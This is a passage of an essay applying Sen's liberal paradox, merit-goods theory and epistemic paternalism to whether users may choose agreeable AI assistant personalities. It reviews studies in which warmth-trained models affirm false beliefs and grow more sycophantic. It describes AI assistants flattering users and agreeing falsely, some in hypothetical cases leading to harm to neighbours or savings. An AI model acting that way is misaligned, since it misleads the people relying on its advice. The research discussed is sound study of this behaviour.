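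This seems right when the objection really is nosy. But in an example by the economist Julian Blau, Suzumura found that the procedure's result depended on which of two people was liberal and on how the protected preferences were combined. The procedure also relies on somebody being liberal. If neither neighbour is, someone else must decide to ignore what they both want, and that decision needs its own justification. Suzumura concluded that a society committed to both principles depends partly on people learning to respect each other's liberty. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, likewise connected the paradox with how people form their preferences when their lives are interdependent.

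Blau's work also suggests that the paradox arises less often than the disputes it seems to describe. He called people meddlers if they care more about overriding someone else's protected choice than about making their own. Ann is a meddler because she would give up her agreeable assistant to take away Ben's. With two people, Sen's circle arises only if both are meddlers. If Ben were indifferent to Ann's setting, he would prefer GG to CC, and they would no longer agree on anything that conflicted with his right.

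Most real objections to other people's assistants are probably one-sided in this way. Suppose a customer's assistant writes a savage review of a waitress. She objects to the instructions he gave it, but he has no view about the instructions she gives her own assistant. The two share no unanimous preference, so the liberal paradox doesn't arise. The review may still harm her, which would be a separate reason to interfere, whether or not the customer agrees.

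### Letting people trade their rights

Others have tried to keep the Pareto principle and make the rights more flexible. Gibbard appealed to the tradition of free contract, in which people may use their rights or bargain them away. At CC, Ann could use her right to switch to an agreeable assistant and reach GC, her favourite. But Ben could then use his right to switch too, leaving them at GG, which she likes less than CC. Roughly, Gibbard treats Ann's right as waived because using it would leave her worse off. The same goes for Ben, so they stay at CC.

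Suzumura examined a case with the same preference structure, about the colours of two people's bedroom walls. He found the result "rather hard to swallow", because each person ends up with a colour they would dislike whatever colour the other had. The fact that both prefer this result to the alternative would be a good defence if they had agreed to it, but Gibbard's rule waives their rights without their agreement.

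A real agreement would avoid that problem. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining is free, people will trade until no further deal can benefit everyone involved, whoever held the rights to begin with. Ann and Ben could both be happier if they agreed to use candid assistants, but each would then have a reason to switch back in secret. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) makes the same point about Sen's characters. If Lewd promises not to read the book and picks up a copy a week later, the state has to make him pay a penalty and imprison him if he won't, which makes the deal sound much less like liberty.

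Enforcing a bargain over assistants would be intrusive even without prison. Ann would have to know what instructions Ben had written, and perhaps what his assistant remembered about him. A developer could make enforcement easier by letting two users lock their settings together, so that neither could change them alone, but Ben could still open an account with another company. Ann and Ben also live next door to each other, whereas in the bus-lane debate thousands of residents would have to find one another and agree.

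The economists Harel and Nitzan make a more radical proposal, that people exchange the rights themselves. Ann would decide Ben's setting and Ben would decide hers. Each would choose candour for the other, resulting in CC. Suzumura objects that choosing for another person by one's own preferences is paternalism, which conflicts with the liberalism the exchange is meant to rescue. He also constructed a case in which such an exchange created a circle among previously consistent rights.

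Bargaining also leaves open who should compensate whom. Ann has to offer Ben something to give up his setting if he is entitled to it, but he has to offer her something to keep it if she is entitled to be free of its effects. Somebody has to decide which of them has the right before they can start negotiating.

### Rights as limits and as permitted moves

Nozick thought Sen was wrong to treat a right as a rule for how society ranks two options. In his view, a right lets a person settle some feature of the world, and society then chooses among the options that remain. If Nozick has a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and picks Massachusetts, the options in which he lives in New York don't belong in society's ranking. On this account, Ann sets her assistant, Ben sets his, and nothing is left for society to choose. They get GG, and their shared preference for CC doesn't override it.

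Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura developed a similar idea in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992). They describe rights as a *game form*, which lists the people involved, the moves each may make and the outcome of every combination of moves. A right is the freedom to choose any permitted move, together with other people's duty not to prevent it. The definition does not include people's preferences.

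Their argument against Sen uses a conformist and a non-conformist choosing shirts, and it carries over easily to assistants. In the earlier case, Ann wants to match Ben, and Ben wants to differ from her. Neither knows what the other will choose, so each avoids the result they would like least. If Ann's worst result is GC, in which she alone gets flattered, she picks C. If Ben's worst result is CC, he picks G, and they end up at CG. Ann would have preferred GG, which differs from CG only in her own setting, so by Sen's definition somebody has violated her right. But she chose her setting herself and nobody interfered, so she suffered no injustice by guessing wrong.

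This seems a better account of what it means to have a right to choose a setting, and it removes Gibbard's clash, since whatever two people freely choose is consistent with both their rights. It doesn't remove Sen's, because in the first version of the example both neighbours pick G and both prefer CC, however we describe their rights. The three economists conjectured that the problem "persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual right". Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has since extended Sen's theorem to people who describe the same events differently, so the problem would remain even if Ben described as encouragement what Ann describes as flattery.

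Anyone who accepts rights of this kind must therefore accept that people will sometimes use them to reach a result they all dislike. That is a drawback, but a bearable one when the dislike is nosy. Other answers have drawbacks too. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* proposes weaker kinds of right that are consistent with the Pareto principle, but it admits that its solutions have deficiencies and leaves the reader to judge which are the least damaging.

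### If Ben's setting harms Ann

So far Ann has had no good reason to object to Ben's assistant. Now suppose Ben asked it whether he could cut down the hedge between their gardens, which stands on Ann's land. The assistant agreed that the hedge was spoiling his light and that any reasonable neighbour would understand, so he cut it down. Ann would like his assistant to be candid from now on, and she might rank the four options exactly as before.

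The theorem applies in the same way to both Anns because it uses only their rankings, not their reasons. Ann prefers GC to GG whether she feels contempt for a flattered neighbour or fears for the rest of her garden. We may be ignoring a victim if we discount that preference as nosy, but counting it in full gives the same power to everyone who disapproves of a neighbour.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether Ben's setting belongs in his protected sphere, because it starts from the assumption that he has a right over some pair of options. Suzumura points out that the formal condition doesn't require the two options to differ only in that person's private affairs. Sen supplied that interpretation through his examples of walls and sleeping positions. The same mathematics would apply if Ben were decisive over whether Ann had a hedge.

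The alternatives to Sen's formulation also require the same decision to be made outside the theory. Nozick says that owning a knife lets him leave it where he likes, "but not in your chest". This case is easy because everyone already agrees whose chest it is. The 1992 article explicitly does not address how a society should decide which moves to permit.

Ben's choice of setting is separate from his choice to use a saw. One might argue that the hedge is no harder a case than the chest, because if Ben's agreeable assistant leads to Ann losing her hedge, then GG and GC differ in more than his private affairs, and he loses his claim to decide between them. But this argument treats them as one choice. The four options don't mention the hedge, so we should add it and compare three possibilities: Ben has an agreeable assistant and the hedge is gone, he has an agreeable one and the hedge is standing,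 or he has a candid one and the hedge is standing.

Ann has a right to complain about Ben sawing her hedge. If the law can deter him from cutting hedges, or make him replace this one, she can have her hedge while he keeps his setting. If she still objects to his setting when her hedge is safe, her remaining objection is nosy. So the harm clearly removes the sawing from Ben's protected sphere, but it removes the setting only if Ann can't be adequately protected while he keeps it.

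The game-form approach is useful here because it allows conditional rights. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura give the example of a right to attend a party, which a person has only if the host has invited them. The exceptions that Mill's principle allows would fit this form. Ben could have a right to an agreeable assistant except when he asks about damaging someone else's property.

*Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem* (Saari and Petron, 2019) proposes that a person should be decisive only if the choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" on others. This is the right kind of condition for assistants, but applying it requires evidence about effects as well as preferences. If Ann's strong dislike of Ben's setting counted as a strong externality by itself, she would still get her way.

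Under Suzumura's proposal, Ben's preference prevails over an alternative only if it would leave the worst-off person better off. That would protect Ann if she were the worst off and Ben's choice made her worse off still. But the condition is too strict for everyday choices, because Ben's taste in assistants usually makes no difference to the worst-off person, and his preference would then get no protection. A very badly off user could also keep the right to make a choice that harms a comfortable neighbour.

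That leaves the question of who should draw the line. Mueller, in *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996), complains that neither Sen nor his successors had discussed where the rights in the paradox come from. He suggests a constitution to which every member of the community agrees. If it protects the right actions, he argues, paradoxes should be unlikely and do little harm when they occur. This is sensible for choices like the colour of one's walls. For assistants, the people writing the constitution would need experiments to find out how often an agreeable setting leads somebody to harm others, for example by cutting down a hedge.

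Suzumura would ask people to rank whole systems of rights along with the outcomes they produce. People can care about how a decision was made as well as what it was. Three children get the same amount of cake whether their father cuts it into equal pieces or they discuss it and agree on equal pieces, but only in the second case do they have a say. Similarly, Ben might be content with a candid assistant he chose but resent the same assistant if a government imposed it. However, Suzumura found that Sen's conflict can reappear when a society decides which rights to grant, so ranking systems of rights doesn't guarantee an answer.

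### The harsh reviewer's assistant

Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on how AI systems learn from human preferences, applies Sen's ideas to an AI assistant. Its example is a hypothetical conference where the assistant learns from each reviewer's past reviews. "Liberal" assistance helps a habitually harsh reviewer write more harsh reviews, because that is evidently how he likes to write. "Illiberal" assistance nudges him towards constructive criticism, in line with the standards of his field.

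The chapter describes a simulation of both policies. Under liberal assistance, the biased reviewers grew harsher. Under illiberal assistance, they improved, but the unbiased reviewers also drifted towards the common standard, and the reviews became more alike. The simulated reviewers behave as the programmer decided, so these results illustrate how each policy could go wrong but don't show what real reviewers would do.

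Stanford suggests that overriding a user's preferences may be justified if they harm third parties, if he formed them under poor conditions, or if many people's preferences add up to a collective harm. It attributes these conditions to "Sen's framework", but Sen's theorem doesn't include them or establish when anyone may override a preference, so they need a separate justification.

Harm to third parties is the strongest of them, because authors can lose publications and jobs over a bad review. But an accurate review that gets a weak paper rejected isn't a harm in Feinberg's sense, so authors can reasonably demand only a fair assessment. A reviewer who marks papers down because they come from an unfashionable university wrongs their authors, even if his manner is charming. So the assistant should challenge a criticism that the paper doesn't support, and has much less reason to soften one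 that is blunt and correct. The textbook also asks whether correcting the reviewer would enforce a justified *nosy* preference. That seems to misdescribe what the authors want, because an author who wants a fair review cares about her own paper and needn't have any opinion about how the reviewer runs his life.

The second condition covers a reviewer who is harsh at two in the morning because he is exhausted. His exhaustion is a reason to doubt that the review expresses his considered view, whether or not an author ever reads it. The assistant could offer to hold the review until morning, so that he can reconsider and still decide for himself. Overriding him would also require establishing that he was tired and didn't mean it. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Stanford warns designers against inferring what people think from how they behave. Short reviews, for instance, may come from busy people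 rather than careless ones. The same caution applies to harsh reviews written late at night, which may come from people who usually work late and are harsh at any hour.

The textbook's hypothetical example of collective harm is authors leaving a field because every review is harsh. That might happen, but somebody would have to show that harshness was driving people out. Correction can also add up to a collective harm. If every assistant steers its user towards the same standard, a field may lose the reviewers who notice what others miss. Stanford worries that junior reviewers and those from under-represented backgrounds would lose their own voices first.

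The textbook's advice, which it calls "structured paternalism", is to follow users' preferences by default, override them only for one of these reasons, explain each override and let users appeal. This is broadly reasonable, and the explanation matters most, because without it a reviewer could submit a review without knowing that the assistant had softened his words. Some of the more detailed advice is harder to accept. The textbook suggests that established experts need less intervention, but an unfair review from a famous professor probably does an author more damage than one from a student. It also lists academic review among the areas where a diversity of views favours liberal assistance, even though academic review is its main example of when to intervene.

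Unlike Ben, the reviewer uses his assistant to write something that goes straight to the person it may hurt, and he writes it in a role the conference gave him. The organisers could ask him to justify each criticism, or turn off the harsh setting in their own reviewing software, without claiming any authority over the assistant he uses at home.

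## Merit goods, public goods and protecting users from themselves

The case for correcting a harsh reviewer rests on the harm he does to the people whose papers he judges. Many objections to agreeable assistants concern harm to the user instead. Suppose a baker wants to open a second shop where the rent is far too high, and every evening her assistant tells her that the plan is brilliant. She may lose her savings. Her friends might wish that somebody had taken the agreeable setting away from her, even if nobody else would lose money. Economists use the term *merit goods* for things that a society promotes beyond what people would choose for themselves, and candid advice could be one.

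### Musgrave's school lunches

Richard Musgrave, a German-born American economist, coined the term *merit goods* in 1957 to fill a gap in the theory of public spending. Economists could already explain why governments pay for *public goods* such as street lighting. It is hard to stop a passer-by from using a street light, and one person's use leaves no less light for others. A free school lunch is different, since a school could turn a child away and two children can't eat the same sandwich. Governments provide the lunches anyway, and Musgrave thought this was because they judged the need too important to leave to the market. *Merit goods* (Cserne and Desmarais-Tremblay, 2021) lists social housing, health services and the arts among his other examples. He also raised the possibility that governments should regulate *demerit goods* such as alcohol and tobacco.

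This conflicts with *consumer sovereignty*. *The normative problem of merit goods in perspective* (Desmarais-Tremblay, 2016) divides that idea into two claims, and a defender of free lunches can deny either. The first is that people choose rationally and know what is good for them. The second is that society should judge its success only by people's preferences.

Someone who denies that people always choose rationally may say that parents don't know what is in a packed lunch, or that they know but keep putting off packing a better one. On this view, the free lunch gives parents what they would choose if they had the knowledge or willpower they lack. Musgrave accepted that this reading is consistent with consumer sovereignty when the policy serves a person's own "higher" preferences, as when a smoker wishes he didn't want cigarettes.

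Late in life, Musgrave came to prefer a reading of merit goods based on community values, in which personal preferences are not all that counts. *Musgrave and the Idea of Community* (Desmarais-Tremblay, 2021) quotes a 1987 passage in which he wrote that people accept some values as members of a community even when their own preferences differ. A man who never visits museums may still think his town should have one and vote for the tax that pays for it. Musgrave thought a community could also restrict drug use as an offence to human dignity, "quite apart from potentially costly externalities".

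Critics suspected that both readings disguised plain paternalism, in which officials override people's choices because they think they know better. Charles McLure, a former student of Musgrave's, called the concept "a normatively empty box". He argued that if a policy corrects a spillover, economists can already justify it without a new term, and if it overrides what people want, no theory built on individual preferences can justify it. McLure was right at least that calling something a merit good doesn't explain why anyone may promote it. In *Merit Goods*, a dictionary entry first published in 1987, Musgrave (2018) conceded that the term has "no generally agreed application".

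### Whether candid advice is a merit good

The baker may not know that her assistant is flattering her. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) discusses a study whose participants couldn't tell sycophantic replies from objective ones and trusted the sycophantic ones more. If she is making that mistake, telling her what the setting does would correct it, and she could then choose for herself. But this explanation gives no reason to interfere if she wrote the instruction herself ("I know the risks, just keep my spirits up").

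Perhaps she wants hard questions when she goes over the accounts in the morning, but switches to the agreeable setting at night because she is tired. She could solve this herself if the developer let her lock the candid setting until she had decided about the lease. Such a lock is easy to defend because it would limit her choice only at her request. A developer who imposed the lock, guessing that her morning preference was her real one, would be harder to defend.

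*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises the further problem that an AI system can create the preference it then satisfies. If months of praise have taught the baker to want praise, her choice of the agreeable setting is weaker evidence that it is good for her. But people also acquire a taste for opera through exposure, and few would call that taste suspect. The paper's test is whether a commitment is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision, and the baker's preference might pass it.

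On the community reading, her town could decide that it values candour as it values learning, and pay for a candid business adviser that any resident could use for free. It wouldn't have to stop her from also using an agreeable assistant, just as providing free school lunches doesn't require banning crisps. Musgrave did argue that people should have to consume some merit goods. But most of his examples are things a government provides, so they support offering candid advice much more strongly than forbidding agreeable assistants.

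Candour also isn't always worth having. A widower may ask whether he should have noticed his wife's illness sooner. An accurate list of the symptoms he missed would hurt him and help nobody. The baker, however, needs the truth about the rent because she is about to sign a lease. If anything here is a merit good, it is accurate advice when a decision depends on it. Even that advice doesn't have to be blunt, since *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that an assistant can be supportive while still offering criticism.

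### Who bears the cost

People who call agreeable assistants "bad for society" may have any of three complaints in mind. The baker's lost savings are an *internality*, a cost to her later self that she overlooks when choosing. If she uses the flattering advice to persuade her sister to lend her £20,000, the sister's loss is a spillover. Only the sister's loss can support a limit under Mill's harm principle, because she is a third party.

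The remaining complaint is that agreeable assistants damage a public good. Suppose most people in a town check a rumour before repeating it. Everyone benefits, including newcomers and those who never check anything, and one resident's benefit takes nothing from another's. A habit of apologising is similar, because people find it easier to admit a fault where others do the same and nobody treats an apology as weakness. Economists count damage to such habits as a kind of spillover, but it needs separate treatment because it has no particular victim.

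It also arises when everyone behaves sensibly. In an invented example, each of a town's 1,000 residents gains 10 units from using an assistant that never asks them for evidence. Each person who uses it slightly weakens the town's habit of checking claims, which takes 0.02 units from every resident. Anyone deciding alone compares a gain of 10 with a personal loss of 0.02 and uses the assistant. When all 1,000 do so, each gains 10 units but loses 20. They are in the same position as Ann and Ben, who both chose agreeable assistants and wished that neither had.

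*Cognitive Debt* (2026) builds an economic model on this idea. Its public good is a society's capacity to check claims, which depends on how much its members practise thinking for themselves. A person who hands her thinking to an AI considers what her skill will be worth to her later, but not what it is worth to everyone who relies on her to catch mistakes. The difference between the two values is the harm she does to others with each unit of practice she gives up. The model covers reliance on AI in general and assumes that reliance weakens skill, so it shows how the damage could happen but not that agreeable settings cause it. A society can often protect a public good by supplying more of it, and *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), which discusses a similar model, makes a mild recommendation of this kind: support for open repositories and for universities that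 look after tested knowledge.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant made people less willing to repair a conflict. This is some evidence on the habit of apologising, but it falls well short of showing that a society's habits have changed. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* quotes a researcher named Perry on how such a change might happen. She says that the "social friction" people meet when they ask each other for advice is unpleasant but teaches them how to get along, and that distorted feedback deprives them of that lesson.

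The philosophers Cody Turner and Nir Eisikovits (2026) write about the moral and epistemic harms of sycophancy, where *epistemic* means to do with knowledge and belief. The distinction is useful, but either kind of harm can fall on the user alone or on other people. The baker's false belief about her rent may harm only her, while a juror's false belief about a defendant may send somebody else to prison. Similarly, a man whose assistant excuses all his faults may become a worse person in ways that harm only him, or he may start treating his children badly.

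### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people use a very agreeable setting and each gains a net 10 units from it. One of them, encouraged by his assistant, does 5,000 units of harm to somebody else. With no limit, the setting produces 10,000 units of benefit and 5,000 of harm, a net gain of 5,000. A ban would prevent the harm but also remove the benefit, leaving society 5,000 units worse off than if it had done nothing.

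Now suppose the developer adds a safeguard that stops the assistant from agreeing when a user describes a plan to act against a particular person. This sometimes interrupts people who meant no harm, and each user loses 1 unit on average. If the safeguard prevents the harm, users lose 1,000 units in total but 5,000 units of harm are avoided, a net gain of 4,000.

The best policy depends on how severe the harm is and how reliably the safeguard prevents it. The table gives the total benefit minus the harm.

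| Harm | No limit | Ban | Safeguard that always works | Safeguard that works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9,500 | 0 | 9,000 | 8,750 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 6,500 |
| 20,000 | −10,000 | 0 | 9,000 | −1,000 |
| 100,000 | −90,000 | 0 | 9,000 | −41,000 |

When the harm is only 500 units, even a perfect safeguard takes more from users than it prevents in harm. Above 1,000 units, a perfect safeguard is best, because it prevents as much harm as a ban and still leaves each user 9 units. A ban is best only if the harm is large and the safeguard unreliable. With a harm of 20,000 units, the safeguard has to work more than 55 per cent of the time to beat a ban, and with a harm of 100,000 it has to work more than 91 per cent of the time. The table also favours the ban by assuming that the dangerous user doesn't move to another company's assistant.

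False alarms also matter. Suppose the safeguard switches the setting off completely for anyone who seems dangerous, so each harmless person it flags loses all 10 units. If the harm is 5,000 units, the safeguard does more damage than it prevents once it flags about 500 harmless people for the one dangerous user it stops. A safeguard triggered by every angry message could easily be that inaccurate, but one triggered only by a named target and a plan probably wouldn't be.

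Adding up everyone's gains hides an unfairness, because the victim receives none of the 10,000 units. In principle the developer could charge each user 5 units and pay the victim 5,000, which would leave the users ahead and the victim no worse off, though for some injuries no payment is enough. If nobody pays, the victim can reasonably object that other people's pleasure doesn't make up for the harm.

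The total is the same if the flattered user bears the 5,000 units herself, as the baker might. But the baker chose the setting and could have turned it off, whereas the victim had no say. A developer can therefore impose the safeguard to protect the victim, but should normally make it optional if only the baker is at risk.

### Improving what people believe

Some philosophers would allow more interference than this when its purpose is to improve people's beliefs. In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman named the practice *epistemic paternalism*. His main example is a judge who keeps evidence of a defendant's past crimes from the jury, expecting jurors to give it too much weight. The judge interferes with the jurors' inquiry without asking for their consent, to make them more likely to reach the truth.

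In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) defends epistemic paternalism on the ground that people overestimate how well they reason. We can see why others should take advice or use aids to reasoning, but we tend not to see why we should. If that is right, an optional candid setting will miss many of the people who would benefit most, since a user who thinks her judgement is excellent has no reason to switch it on.

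Ahlstrom-Vij sets two conditions on such interference. The epistemic reasons for it must fit with the other reasons that apply, such as respect for people's rights. There must also be good evidence that it will improve some people's beliefs without making anyone's worse. A ban on agreeable assistants would probably fail the second condition. A law student might use one to build the strongest case for a view she intends to attack, and she would understand the view less well without it. An assistant that adds the main objection to an agreeable reply would be much more likely to pass. It also takes nothing away from the user, unlike Goldman's judge, who withholds evidence.

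The standard examples are also less paternalistic than they look. A jury decides what happens to the defendant, so the judge is protecting him at least as much as the jurors. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, describes a health department that makes doctors use statistical models so that they won't overrate their own skill, but a wrong diagnosis would harm their patients. These cases support requiring candid assistance for people who judge or treat others professionally, but give much less support to correcting the baker, whose mistake would harm only her.

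Interference can also go wrong when whoever interferes doesn't know what else the user knows. Suppose an employee asks whether her manager is sidelining her, and the assistant leaves out a real sign of it, a cancelled budget meeting, to avoid feeding her suspicion. She also knows that two colleagues are looking for new jobs, and with both facts she would have realised that her whole department was about to close. The omission kept her from wrongly believing that she was being sidelined, but it also kept her from learning about the closure, which mattered more.

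### Raz and worthwhile choices

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, defended a liberal form of *perfectionism*, the view that a state may help people live good lives and needn't be neutral about what makes a life good. Autonomy is central to his account of a good life. An autonomous person partly creates her own life by choosing among worthwhile options. Raz thought autonomy had value only in the pursuit of something good, so freely choosing a worthless option doesn't make it any better.

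A government that accepted this could subsidise candid advisers and teach schoolchildren to notice flattery, but it would have a much weaker case for a ban. Raz argued that coercing people out of worthless but harmless pursuits disrespects them and restricts their autonomy far more widely than is needed to block those pursuits. Unlike Mill, though, he allowed coercion to prevent harm to the person coerced, and he understood harm largely as damage to someone's ability to lead an autonomous life. His view might therefore justify banning an assistant that left a user unable to judge anything without its approval, but it would not justify banning one that merely used a flattering nickname.

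### Sunstein's personalised help

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein prefers steering people's choices to forbidding them. His *Liberal AI* (2026) proposes "Choice Engines", AI systems that help people choose by making up for missing information and common biases. Because people care about different things, he wants them to keep "a high degree of freedom of choice", even where a choice harms their future selves (internalities) or affects others (spillovers).

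In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) bases his argument for personalised help on the failures of treating everybody alike. He reports that calorie labels seem to influence people with good self-control more than the people they are meant to help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. A ban, by contrast, can take a product away from people who benefit greatly from it to help people who would lose only a little by keeping it.

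A Choice Engine for personality settings might detect that the baker had asked for encouragement and was about to sign a five-year lease. It could then offer her one candid review of the plan, which she could refuse, without interrupting users who were only complaining about the weather. This seems a good answer to internalities. It is a weaker answer to spillovers, because differences in taste are a reason to let people decide which harms to accept themselves, but not which to impose on others. The sister's £20,000 is worth the same to her however much the baker values encouragement.

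Brendan McCord, in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, objects that somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. If the baker says she would rather open the shop and fail than never try, a Choice Engine may classify this as overconfidence when it is what she values. McCord also argues that people learn to judge by judging. Someone who always accepts good recommendations gets what she wants but gradually stops deciding what to want, so a free choice means less. He cites an experiment in which school students with ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice work but 17 per cent lower on an exam without it. This result may not extend from schoolwork to decisions about one's own life.

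McCord's point about practice also counts against flattery. A baker whose assistant tells her every evening that her plan is brilliant gets no more practice in judging rents than one whose assistant tells her what to do. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) suggests that assistants should ask Socratic questions. The baker's assistant might ask how many loaves a day she would have to sell to cover the rent. She would do the sum herself and still be free to sign the lease, whatever the answer.

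### Who judges, and for whom

Any policy that promotes candour needs somebody to decide what counts as candid advice, and Croce notes that philosophers have written little about who is entitled to interfere in this way. Desmarais-Tremblay recounts the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1944 warning that talk of communal needs lets a ruling elite impose its own preferences. Musgrave thought the idea of community was indispensable but agreed that it becomes dangerous "when abused". He rejected rule by a benevolent despot and held that policies on merit goods must be ones the population could accept under ideal conditions of deliberation.

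This worry is much less serious for facts than for values. Whether the baker's sales would cover the rent doesn't depend on who is in power. But there is no such independent answer to whether a grown-up daughter owes her parents a weekly visit, so an assistant that treated one view of family duty as the candid one would be taking sides. A rule against stating falsehoods would therefore be far safer than a rule requiring an assistant to challenge its user's values.

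Imposing one standard could also make people think alike, as it made the simulated reviewers write alike. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of this kind of uniformity, because an AI system's contribution to knowledge depends on the data it can access and how it divides its attention. This is a reason to let developers make assistants candid in different ways.

Comfort deserves more weight than many critics of sycophancy give it. *Characterizing the spiral*, an article about delusions associated with AI, notes that users in mental health contexts experience kind and validating replies as positive. In the worked example, suppose 50 of the 1,000 users are lonely or anxious and gain 100 units each instead of 10. The total benefit rises from 10,000 to 14,500, so a ban would have to prevent much more harm to be worthwhile. These 50 users would also lose the most from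 a ban.

The reply is that comfort can itself do damage. The same article argues that the feeling of being understood may strengthen a delusion whatever the assistant says. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube comments about AI companions, found that people with very different attitudes to the technology worried that companions agree too readily. One commenter was glad to have a husband who disagreed with her, but a lonely user may have to choose between an agreeable companion and nobody. It is also uncertain how often companions harm lonely users. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, treats emotional reliance among some heavy users as an observed risk, but many of the dangers of commercial design as hypotheses that need testing.

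Much of this comfort comes from warmth, which a rule against sycophancy would still allow. But some people want agreement itself, at least for an evening, and they should be able to have it if nobody else will be harmed.

### Defaults, friction and warnings

A developer can discourage an agreeable setting without removing it. It can make a more candid assistant the default, explain what the agreeable setting does, or add what Sunstein calls "are you sure you want to?" questions. Researchers disagree about how well such nudges work in general. According to a 2022 analysis cited by Koralus, no evidence that they work remains after correcting for journals' preference for publishing positive results. Developers therefore have reason to test each measure, although the GPT-4o update showed that changing a default can change what millions of people read.

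Defaults work best for protecting shared habits, because those depend on what most people do. If most residents keep an assistant that asks for evidence, the town's standards may survive even if a few hundred people switch that setting off. Defaults are much less useful against a rare and serious harm, because a person who wants his assistant to support a grudge will change the setting.

Warnings, like calorie labels, may deter the wrong people. A cautious user who wanted some encouragement reads the warning and gives up the setting, while a furious one clicks past it. So a developer should judge a warning by whether it discourages the people most likely to hurt someone and by how much comfort everyone else loses, not by how many people it discourages.

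Other measures change the reply without limiting which personalities users may choose. According to Sentinel Colorado, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a chatbot is less likely to be sycophantic if it first turns the user's statement into a question. A landlord who types "I was right to keep the deposit" would get an answer to "Was I right to keep the deposit?" This would help a user who never meant to ask for flattery, but it would do less for one who had told his assistant always to take his side. In that case, the developer would have to decide whether protecting the tenant's money justified overruling him.

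## Tests of whether a warmer tone makes models less accurate

If a model can be friendly without agreeing falsely, a developer can let a landlord choose how friendly his assistant sounds and still stop it from wrongly telling him he was right to keep a tenant's deposit. But if friendliness reliably leads to false agreement, users who choose a warmer tone also get a less accurate assistant, and there is a case for limiting that choice too. Researchers have tested this mostly by making models warmer and counting their mistakes.

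### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies to sound warmer while keeping the same meaning and facts. Then they fine-tuned (further trained) five existing models on the rewritten replies. The models ranged from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, and all date from 2024.

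Each model answered questions with checkable answers before and after this training. Error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points for medical questions, 8.4 for questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 for disinformation and 4.9 for trivia. The average rise for plain questions was 7.43 points, below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. This is still a large increase, because the original models got only 4 to 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task.

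The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. In their example, a user says they feel down, asks whether the Earth is flat, and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. Across the tests, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, 11 points when they stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when they combined a false belief with an emotion. Anger and happiness alone made no significant difference.

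Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. This could hurt other people, because users consult assistants when they are upset about somebody, whereas a false belief about the shape of the Earth rarely hurts anyone else.

Extra training of any kind might have made the models less accurate, so the researchers also trained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b scored lower on knowledge, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily have missed the increase in errors.

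One reservation is that the researchers counted "validating language" as part of warmth. A model trained on thousands of validating replies may learn to validate whatever it is told. If warmth means only a friendly tone, the researchers were also training the model to be agreeable.

### Whether warmth did the damage

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training conversations caused much of the loss in accuracy, whatever their tone. They used a larger set of ChatGPT conversations to train two versions of three small models, one on warm replies and the other on the original replies. On questions about misconceptions, both versions of their Llama model lost 9 points. On trivia, their DeepSeek model lost 5 points after training on warm replies and 14 after training on the originals. Shi and colleagues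 think casual conversations prepare models poorly for factual tests.

This is hard to reconcile with the cold models, which learned from similar conversations and mostly stayed accurate. The cold comparison covered only the three larger models, so it's possible that small models are easier to damage. Or learning to be direct may have made the cold models more accurate and hidden any damage from the training itself. Training the larger models on unaltered replies would help distinguish between these explanations. For now, we know that warm training produced less accurate models than cold training, but not how much of the loss came from warmth.

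Shi and colleagues' results are less informative about sycophancy. Their models gave the sycophantic answer more than 93 per cent of the time before any extra training, so warmth could hardly have made them worse. But training on warm replies to questions like those in the tests lowered the three models' honesty scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. When the researchers instead trained the models to match their tone to the task, with firm replies to users who wanted agreement and warm ones to users who wanted support, two models lost 6 and 8 points and the third gained 20. A developer can therefore avoid at least some of the drop in honesty by not training a model to be warm about everything.

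### Asking for warmth

People who use ChatGPT or Claude choose a personality by picking a preset or writing an instruction, so tests of instructions are more relevant to them than tests of retrained models. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three models to be warm, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent than after training, but it still reached 14 points in one model when users stated false beliefs.

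Shi and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on the model. As they made the instructions warmer, GPT-4o-mini's score on school mathematics fell from 91.5 to 84.6 per cent. But a warm instruction raised a small Llama model's score on the same test from 39 to 65 per cent, perhaps because the long instruction also helped it to reason. The same instruction halved the Llama model's score on medical reasoning. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts kept GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score within about a point of the baseline. Even under the best instruction, sycophancy stayed at 89 per cent in GPT-4o-mini and 77 per cent in Llama.

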